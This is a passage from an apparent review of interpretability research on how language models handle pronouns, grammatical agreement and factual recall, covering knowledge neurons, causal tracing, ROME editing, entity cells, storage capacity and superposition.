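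The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the third. L17H9's attention pattern is clearest at the last token, but its output there can affect the selection heads mainly through their queries, and the queries made no difference. Its measured effect on those heads comes through the values at "sister", where its attention pattern may be quite different. The patching shows that L17H9 matters, and the attention weights suggest that it distinguishes groups from other phrases, but these findings come from different positions in the sentence.

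The researchers found heads with similar attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium. They acknowledge that they didn't establish that the circuit is unique to coreference, so the same heads may well take part in other tasks. Even L13H6, the head with the most obvious connection to pronouns, probably does something more general, because it closely resembles head 5-4 in BERT, which also linked names and other nouns to their earlier mentions. Patching a late MLP block had a strong effect on the plural pronoun, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't investigate what that block does.

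### Gendered pronouns and MLP layers

The MLP blocks seem to be central to another kind of pronoun choice, which depends on gender. In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They compared such prompts with versions that begin "That person", which give no clue to gender. They then used an automated search that deletes connections between components one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output.

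The resulting circuit first processes the name in layer 0 and then in several MLP blocks, most importantly those in layers 3 and 5. Two heads, in layers 4 and 6, copy gender information from the name to the word "is". The MLP block in layer 7 processes that information at "is", and two more heads, in layers 9 and 10, copy it to the end of the prompt. The final MLP blocks, in layers 10 and 11, have the largest direct effect on the pronoun. MLP blocks matter more relative to heads in this circuit than in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name.

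It is surprising that gender information passes through "is", since that word has no gender. The model seems to collect information about the subject there before using it, much as some number information reaches the preposition in pythia-1b. However, this kind of search can miss backup connections. When either of two connections is enough, it deletes the first one it tries and keeps the other, so the circuit it finds may be smaller than the model's actual circuit.

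*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a later search on gendered pronouns that could select individual neurons as well as whole blocks and heads. In the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL, the search retained MLP neurons only in the first six, about 11,000 of the 38,400 there. It also retained 31 of the 500 heads, most of them in layers 13 to 19. This order is consistent with neurons computing a name's gender and heads then moving that information. Pythia-1b's agreement circuit, by contrast, has only 18 neurons. The models, tasks and criteria all differ, so the comparison can't show that gender is spread more widely than number, but it does show that not every search produces a small circuit.

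### What template sentences leave untested

Yao and colleagues did more than most to test their circuit on other sentences. Its sufficiency was 89% when a relative clause such as "that liked the doctor" separated the subject from the verb, 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. It was also 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, for which the researchers wrote the opposite-number versions.

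When the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. The swap reduced the model's preference from a gap of 3.70 to 0.56 but no longer reversed it. The plural neurons and the head may still work as before, with different neurons choosing the verb when the previous word isn't a noun, but nobody has checked this yet. If that explanation is right, the eight neurons in the last stage handle verb agreement only in a particular position.

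The Wikipedia sentences are also less varied than natural text. All 80 begin with "The", most continue with a noun and a preposition ("The origins of Imagism are"), and both forms of the subject had to be single tokens. Every plural subject in the swap experiments ends in "-s", so these experiments can't distinguish a circuit that responds to plural meaning from one that responds to the plural ending. Subjects like "children" or "people" would help separate the two. A subject like "the guard and the doctor" would be a harder test, because it takes a plural verb but contains no plural noun. Dang and colleagues' group-forming head suggests that such phrases may need a different mechanism, at least for pronouns.

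The pairs also limit which uses of a neuron an experiment can detect. Yao and colleagues compared only the scores of singular and plural verbs. Their ten plural neurons respond to plural nouns even in a phrase like "The guards", before the model has to choose a verb. The same activations could also help the model write "they" instead of "it" in the next sentence, or "their" instead of "its", but comparing the scores of "is" and "are" would not reveal this.

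## Testing whether one neuron holds one fact

Even if a model's grammar neurons serve many functions, each fact could still have its own neuron. Dai and colleagues searched for neurons that express particular facts in the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the neurons at the blank that contributed most to the right answer.

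### Picking out knowledge neurons

Their attribution score uses a method called integrated gradients:

score = w × (average over α from 0 to 1 of the gradient of P at αw)

Here w is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P is the probability of the correct answer. The experimenter scales the activation up from zero in 20 steps and averages the gradients, because a single gradient can be misleading. Suppose raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 lifts the probability of "Dublin" from 0.3 to 0.8, and raising it further to its normal value of 2 changes nothing. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a score based on that point alone would be zero, but the integrated score is 0.5.

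The selection took four steps:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for each fact.
2. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass on a large share of the prompts, initially 70%. This is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording.
4. Raise or lower that share until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

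Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. This number is small because of a choice they made in the fourth step, so the overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation instead, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Knowledge neurons in BERT therefore seem fairly specific, at least to a relation. But these averages don't separate out pairs of facts about the same subject, so a neuron for Ireland in general could look as specific as one for its capital.

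Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The method used to select the neurons partly guarantees the first result. It scores each neuron by adding up a gradient along a path, which gives the total change, so the score equals the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. About 71% of the probability remained after the neurons were set to zero, so they are probably not the only place where BERT stores the fact.

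A more independent test used sentences from web searches. With the object masked, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object of their fact, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. The neurons for the fact about Ireland had an activation of 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the country's capital and largest city, but only 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. Both sentences mention Dublin and Ireland, so the neurons must respond to something closer to the relation between them.

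Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the neurons' value vectors. They subtracted the vector of the old answer and added eight times the vector of the new one. BERT then gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, while the same change to random neurons never worked.

Later support comes from larger models. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. The researchers used simple questions to identify neurons for each fact, then set both groups to zero while the model answered the combined question. This made the models get 64% to 92% of their previously correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. Amplifying the neurons corrected 31% to 38% of the wrong answers,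 compared with 1% to 18% for random neurons.

Neurons found with one kind of question evidently matter for another. But the study assumes that a fact depends on the same neurons in every context. Its comparison with random neurons also can't show that the neurons it found are specific to the two facts, because removing neurons that help answer questions in general would do similar damage.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

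Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They first run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then run it with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses information about which landmark the prompt names. With the noise still in place, they restore one activation at a time from the normal run.

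Two differences in the probability of the correct answer then measure what was lost and what came back:

total effect = P(normal) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 with the noise and 0.5 after restoring one activation, the total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.4.

Across 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 of those points, at layer 15. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers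 recall properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later copy this information to the position where the model answers.

They tested this idea with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix W of one MLP block. The columns of W are the value vectors of the block's neurons. ROME treats the whole matrix as a memory. Its key, k, is the list of all the neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name, and its value, v, is the block's output. To insert a new fact, ROME first finds an output v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that k produces v:

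W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Dividing by it reduces the change along activation patterns that are common in other text.

In a simplified example, a block has three neurons, C has no effect, and the output is one number, the score of "Paris". The weights are (0, 0, 3). The Space Needle activates the neurons at (2, 1, 0), so the output is 0. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editor wants an output of 5. Λ is 5 / (2² + 1²) = 1, so the weights become (2, 1, 3), and the Space Needle now gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The edit doesn't affect a landmark that activates only the third neuron, but it unintentionally raises the output from 3 to 5 for a landmark that activates the neurons at (0, 2, 1).

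The edit changes the value vector of every neuron active on the subject, so even a perfect edit would not show that a single neuron stored the fact. Meng and colleagues say their view of memory differs from the neuron-by-neuron view. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

As an editing method, ROME was much more successful than changing knowledge neurons. The table shows how often each method succeeded across 7,500 attempts to insert a false fact into GPT-2 XL. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

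| Model | New answer beats the old one | The same for paraphrases | Correct answer still preferred for similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The new association therefore affected more than the sentence used to insert it. But each edit works in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to a city and linking that city to the Space Needle require two separate edits.

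### Where tracing and editing disagree

A successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. If it did, editing a layer should work best for the facts that causal tracing locates there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

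The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

Tracing had little to predict in this experiment because the average edit scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three more editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Even when the editing task closely resembled causal tracing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

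Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. If so, an edit in one layer can override information from the others, and its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact. This weakens the evidence from both ROME and knowledge-neuron edits. It doesn't invalidate causal tracing, which measures where information about the fact passes through the model rather than where an edit can change it.

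Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tested which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only a few selected layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. In their illustration of this search, the name can go straight to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

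Most facts needed more than one layer, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step that the answer depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. Their experiments keep or skip whole layers, so they can't show how many neurons a fact needs. One neuron could still be vital at one of these steps, but it could not retrieve the fact alone if several layers have to act in turn.

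### The same methods applied to grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to grammar as well as facts. They searched BERT for the "knowledge neurons" behind determiners, such as "those" in "those horses" and "that" in "that horse". Across 283 determiner-noun combinations, the search kept returning the same two neurons. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 appeared for every combination with "these" or "those", and neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared for most combinations with "this" or "that".

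Dai and colleagues' method returned the same neurons for hundreds of nouns. The method is designed to return a handful of neurons for any behaviour, but not the same ones each time, so this overlap is good evidence that BERT has neurons for grammatical number and doesn't need a separate neuron for each phrase.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which the search hadn't included. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural but doesn't require one, as "scattered rioting" shows. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a strict grammatical rule.

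The neurons also had a limited effect on BERT's predictions. Switching them off lowered the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the correct determiner from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in any of the four determiner tests. For facts, an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that editing knowledge neurons changed the answer as intended in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

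Niu and colleagues then gave ROME two harder tests than paraphrasing:

- **Symmetry.** If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". In their example, GPT-2 XL still said "Italy".
- **Synonyms.** After an edit that sends people with a toothache to a lawyer, people with "tooth pain" should go to a lawyer too. The edited model still sent them to a dentist.

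On larger sets of facts, between 96% and 100% of the edits worked on the original wording, but success rates were much lower on tests of symmetry and synonyms. A grammatical edit was equally narrow, as changing "are" to "is" after "The authors" had no effect on the verb after "The pilots". Meng and colleagues had found that MLP blocks act first and attention later. This pattern was much less clear when Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement, and even some facts didn't show it.

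They conclude that the knowledge neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification" and that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which don't amount to knowledge. The synonym results support this well, because they suggest that an edit attaches to particular words. The symmetry test is less relevant to whether one neuron holds one fact, because a model could use one neuron to get from Canada to Ottawa and another to get from Ottawa to Canada. Each neuron would store a one-way association, even if neither contained knowledge in a philosopher's sense.

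### The same neurons for different facts

A neuron that holds one fact should be important for that fact and not for others. Balogh (2026) tested this in *Darkness Visible* by using integrated gradients to rank the neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 small on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold.

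Balogh had already studied the block's behaviour on ordinary text and identified 27 neurons that he describes as a routing program. Some push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", while others lower the scores of wrong candidates or respond to paragraph boundaries. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a fact came from this group. Random selection would give 0.18, though Balogh acknowledges that this baseline is too low, because neurons that affect many predictions will naturally rank highly.

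Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose on 17 of the 20 prompts and clearly fell on only one. Balogh argues that attention heads had already written the answer into the residual stream, and that these neurons mostly adjusted its strength. He says integrated gradients measure a neuron's influence on the answer, not whether the neuron stores it.

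Four of the eight recurring neurons also appear in the lists that Niu and colleagues compiled for grammar in GPT-2, although neither paper makes the comparison. Neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910, which belong to the group that pushes towards common words, are on the list for masculine reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Neuron 2173 is on the list for singular verbs. A neuron that shifts probability between common words and everything else would affect both "himself" and "Paris", so it could look like a pronoun neuron in one study and a fact neuron in another.

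The rise of 8.0 points is puzzling because setting a single neuron with a positive attribution score to zero lowers the probability of the answer. Removing 20 such neurons could raise the probability only if they interacted strongly. The ranking may instead have included neurons with large negative scores, which lower the answer's probability. Dai and colleagues' threshold would have excluded these, so the two studies may be describing slightly different kinds of neuron.

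The study also tested only one layer of one small model, on 20 prompts. Meng and colleagues describe recall in the middle layers, so the last layer is an unlikely place to find it, and Balogh accepts that MLP blocks in middle layers promote correct answers. The result doesn't transfer easily to BERT either, where knowledge neurons for different relations hardly overlapped. But the study does show that a high attribution score on a factual prompt isn't enough to identify a neuron that stores a fact.

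### Cells for people and places

The strongest evidence for single-purpose neurons in factual recall concerns entities instead of individual facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other named thing. They used 200 popular entities and short prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and converted it to a z-score, which measures how unusual the activation is compared with 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by stability:

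S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean z of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. One with a mean of 12 but a standard deviation of 12 scores only 12, because its response depends heavily on the prompt. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate "entity cell".

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, although the ranking covered every layer. The cell for Barack Obama, neuron 10941 in layer 2, remained the top candidate for most misspellings and variants of his name. The cell for Paris was the same in several scripts, and the one for the FBI was the same whether the prompt used the acronym or the full name. These cells therefore respond to more than a fixed string of letters. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same cell.

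Yona and colleagues then tested whether each cell affects recall of its own entity by multiplying the cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. At −3, the Obama cell lowered the model's score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but its score for facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss of recall.

A factor of −3 makes the cell write the reverse of its value vector at three times the normal strength, so it may steer the model away from Obama instead of only removing access to information about him. As with the doses in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the test shows that the cell can disrupt recall of one entity, but not that recall depends on the cell. The selectivity is still impressive, because the same treatment barely affected recall of other entities.

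For the reverse test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the activations at "X" to the average over many entities and then turned on a single cell. Given the real names of the 131 entities, the model had the right answer among its top five tokens on 109 of 262 questions. Turning on the matching entity's cell recovered 63.3% of these 109 answers. Using the average activations alone recovered 1.8%, as did turning on a different entity's cell. Using five cells instead of one helped with only one more entity.

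The researchers tried nine injection strengths, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity, which makes the result look better than a fixed strength would. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if each strength worked by chance on 1.8% of questions, choosing the best of nine could raise this to no more than about 16%. But the higher strengths push the activation far outside its normal range, so the test is better evidence of what a neuron can do than of what it usually does.

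The effects were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Cells that pass the amnesia test, out of 200 | Of these, entities that pass the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also reduced recall for the control entity, so the effect was less selective. Qwen3-8B fell in between, with candidate cells in early layers but weaker effects than in Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from the training data. They also note that their method favours single neurons and could miss entities that a model represents with a group of neurons. The study deliberately chose well-known entities, so less popular ones may not have cells at all.

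Some cells in Qwen2.5 belong to more than one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at that word, so these cells may respond to the word more than to the entity. Madrid and Atlético both passed the amnesia test, even though it suppressed the same neuron for both. The list also includes titles that are common words, such as the films "Up" and "Cars" and the television series "Friends". Testing whether their cells also respond to those words in ordinary sentences would require a broad sample of text.

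### Access, routing and storage

The Obama cell comes closer than any other unit so far to a grandmother cell, but it helps the model recall many facts about one person rather than one particular fact. Yona and colleagues describe such cells as providing access to "distributed factual circuits". The cell can signal that a name refers to Obama without containing his wife's name. Later layers would use this signal to find whichever fact the prompt requires.

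The findings also come from different stages of recall. Entity cells are in early layers, at the end of the subject's name. Causal tracing finds its strongest effects at the same position but in middle layers. The neurons that Dai and colleagues identified are mostly in the last layers of BERT, at the blank where it produces the answer. Early neurons may identify the subject, several middle layers may retrieve its properties, and late neurons may adjust the scores of possible answers. All of these neurons could affect whether a model says that Obama's spouse is Michelle, so this effect alone doesn't distinguish them.

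An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by ablating one neuron and testing the model on other facts as well. The table shows the expected results for a neuron that the model needs to recall Obama's spouse, assuming that no other component compensates for the loss.

| Function of the neuron | Obama's spouse | Obama's birthplace | Trump's spouse | The capital of Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
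| Stores one fact | lost | intact | intact | intact |
| Gives access to an entity | lost | lost | intact | intact |
| Serves one relation | lost | intact | lost | intact |
| Routes answers in general | changed | changed | changed | changed |

Yona and colleagues' results fit the second row, but their main evaluation tested no more than two questions per entity. A stronger test would use dozens of relations for each entity and set the neuron to its average activation instead of a negative multiple. It would also help to run the reverse experiment, injecting the Obama neuron into a prompt about X. This should bring back Obama's birthplace, party and spouse if the neuron gives access to the entity, but only his spouse if it stores just his marriage.

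Even a neuron that fits the first row might not store the fact. It could be passing on an answer from an earlier layer, like the hypothetical "Dublin" neuron N. An experimenter could check this by patching the residual stream just before the neuron to see whether the answer is already there. If it isn't, the experimenter could then freeze the neuron and all earlier layers, and train only the later layers to name a different spouse. If the neuron only identifies Obama, ablating it should make the model lose the new answer. If the neuron stores the original fact, it will still raise the score of "Michelle", and ablating it should make the new answer more likely.

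## Storage theory: why a network would share neurons between facts

Experiments on single neurons can cover only a small part of the knowledge stored in a model. Theorists ask more generally how many neurons a network would need if every fact had its own, and how many it would need if facts shared them.

### A network of separate cells

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a network that comes close to having fact cells. They wanted to study how fine-tuning teaches a transformer to use facts it already has, so they wrote the weights of its MLP block by hand. Every subject, relation and answer has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. For each pair of a subject and an answer, the block contains three neurons:

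1. One detects the subject and any relation that links it to the answer, and writes the answer.
2. One detects the subject and the answer, and writes the relation.
3. One detects the answer and the relation, and writes the subject.

A neuron's activation is the square of its dot product with the input. For a question about the capital of Ireland, the input is the sum of the vectors for "Ireland" and "capital". The first neuron for Ireland and Dublin matches both vectors, so its dot product is 2 and it adds 4 to the score of "Dublin". Every other neuron matches at most one, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.

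Even these neurons aren't strictly fact cells. If Dublin is both the capital and the largest city of Ireland, the same neuron serves both facts. It also has an activation of 1 on questions about Ireland's currency or the capital of France. Someone who recorded only activations would see it respond to Ireland and to capitals in general, although its designers gave it a single pair.

The full construction needs three neurons for every possible pair, but removing the neurons for pairs that no relation links does no harm. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or 352,256 neurons. With three neurons per linked pair, it could hold about 117,000 pairs. Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular sets an even tighter limit. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the subjects, relations and answers would have to share at most 4,096 perpendicular vectors.

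### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much models store by training them on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must contain to reproduce them. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would be 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so this is enough for 1.4 billion such facts.

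In another early estimate, *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) calculated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, an online database. At that rate, 7 billion parameters would hold about 100 million facts.

Later estimates vary with the data and the training method. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for random data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits on its larger sets of random facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for random labels.

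An ordinary model probably stores fewer facts than these figures suggest, because many facts appear rarely in its training text and it has to learn other things too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training, and by another factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was useless. At that capacity, 7 billion parameters would still hold 350 million bits, or 35 million facts of 10 bits each, which is about 300 times as many as the separate cells could hold.

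Storing each fact in its own neurons is wasteful because neurons are large. In Llama 2, a gated neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so using three neurons for a single fact takes 36,864 parameters.

This comparison doesn't prove that facts share MLP neurons, because a model can store facts elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li measured nearly the same capacity in models with no MLP layers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention matrices or the MLP block.

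### Storing facts on top of one another

Several facts can share the same neurons if each neuron's value vector is the sum of all the answers, each weighted by the neuron's activation on the matching question.

Suppose two neurons must store the capitals of Ireland, France and Italy. Their activations are (1, 0) for Ireland, (−0.5, 0.87) for France and (−0.5, −0.87) for Italy. By the rule, one unit of activation in neuron 1 adds 1 to the score of "Dublin" and subtracts 0.5 from both "Paris" and "Rome". One unit in neuron 2 adds 0.87 to "Paris" and subtracts 0.87 from "Rome". The table gives the approximate scores of Dublin, Paris and Rome, in that order.

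| Question | Both neurons | Neuron 1 ablated | Neuron 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| France | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Italy | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

With both neurons, the network gets all three capitals right. Without neuron 1, it gets only Ireland's wrong. Neuron 1 is active on all three questions, and its value vector contains part of all three facts, but an experimenter who saw only the effect of removing it could easily conclude that it stores just the fact about Dublin.

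Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, apply this rule to gated neurons with random detecting vectors. They prove that the smallest gap between the score of a right answer and that of any wrong one, the margin, is at least:

margin ≥ 1 − C × √(F log F / (m × d))

Here F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the number of dimensions in the question and answer vectors, and C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact in question, and the rest is cross-talk from all the other facts. The margin stays positive as long as m × d is large enough compared with F log F, which gives the capacity theorem:

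W = Θ(m × d) = Θ(F log F)

W is the number of parameters, and Θ means that the quantities grow at the same rate, up to constant factors. The theorem assumes that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they cluster together, the network needs more parameters.

No other design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If each of F questions can have any of F answers, there are F^F possible sets of facts, and specifying one of them takes F × log₂ F bits. A network that stores a fixed number of bits per parameter therefore needs parameters in proportion to F log F.

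With one neuron per fact, the number of parameters instead grows as F × d. For a million facts and 4,096 dimensions, log₂ F is about 20, so sharing neurons reduces the number of parameters by a factor of roughly 4,096 / 20, or 200, ignoring constants.

Training can find such compact solutions. In Garcia and colleagues' experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the best hand-built version. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) also describes a trained one-layer transformer that reached a capacity of about m × d on short inputs. These networks were small and trained on artificial facts, often nearly as many as they could store, and these conditions strongly favored sharing neurons between facts.

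### Superposition

Cross-talk stays small because vectors in a high-dimensional space can easily be almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Among 100,000 random directions, only about one pair should have a cosine larger than 0.1.

With superposition, a model can represent many more features, meaning properties of the text, than it has dimensions. But reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If k others are active at equal strength, this cross-talk typically adds up to about √k/64 of the signal, or 5% for 10 features and 16% for 100. With 4,096, it is as large as the signal, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

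*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that share a single number, h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. Recovery fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. The squared error, summed over the two features and averaged over inputs, is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a network that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other. The ReLU is necessary because a linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance.

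Storing features this way takes fewer neurons than computing with them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof that many kinds of task with n outputs need at least about √(n log n) neurons, whereas the number of dimensions needed just to represent n features can grow as slowly as log n.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Having more features than neurons makes some neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out.

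Suppose a model has two neurons and represents only two features, French text and computer code. French text gives the neurons activations of (0.71, 0.71), and code gives them (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so they look polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

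Features can also come to share a neuron by chance. Spectral Superposition describes research in which random starting weights happened to align several features with one neuron, and training then reinforced the overlap even though the network had enough neurons to keep the features apart. A neuron may also respond to a single concept that people don't recognise, so that the examples that activate it most strongly only seem unrelated.

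The 3.6 patterns per neuron that Geva and colleagues' students found therefore don't show that the model had run out of neurons.

### Facts in the embeddings

Basareh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a residual stream only 19 numbers wide to memorise 49,920 random facts. Its MLP block has 76 neurons, so there are more than 650 facts per neuron.

Most of the information must be in the embedding table, though, rather than in those neurons. The table, which gives each token its starting vector, makes up 99% of the model. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, and the other 4,617 parameters could hold at most 148,000 bits, even at 32 bits each.

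Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain how a network can share neurons between facts. In their small transformers, a subject's embedding is roughly a sum of its answers, such as a person's birthplace, occupation and language, and the MLP block selects the one that answers the question. To test this, they froze a trained MLP block, invented new facts and rewrote only the subject embeddings to match. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so its MLP neurons had learned to select answers in a way that didn't depend on the original facts. Removing a neuron from such a block could damage one relation for many subjects, much as removing relation-specific neurons did in Llama 2.

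Their evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. In five models, linear probes (simple trained classifiers) could often read a subject's attributes from the residual stream at the end of the subject's name. The probes worked best 50% to 80% of the way through the layers and less well on the initial embeddings, so earlier layers may add the facts to the stream. The probes can't show whether those layers use separate or shared neurons to do this.

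### Which facts might have their own cells

These results make it very unlikely that a model with tens of millions of facts has a separate neuron for each, but some facts could still have their own. Reserving 1% of Llama 2 7B's MLP neurons, for example, would be enough for about 3,500 facts to have one each.

Frequent facts are the most plausible candidates for having their own neurons. In Shi and colleagues' example, sharing causes errors only when both features are active, so it helps less as the features become more common. Once each is active at least half the time, sharing is no better than storing one and ignoring the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may give its most important or frequent features their own neurons and compress the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes rare features as the natural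 candidates for superposition.

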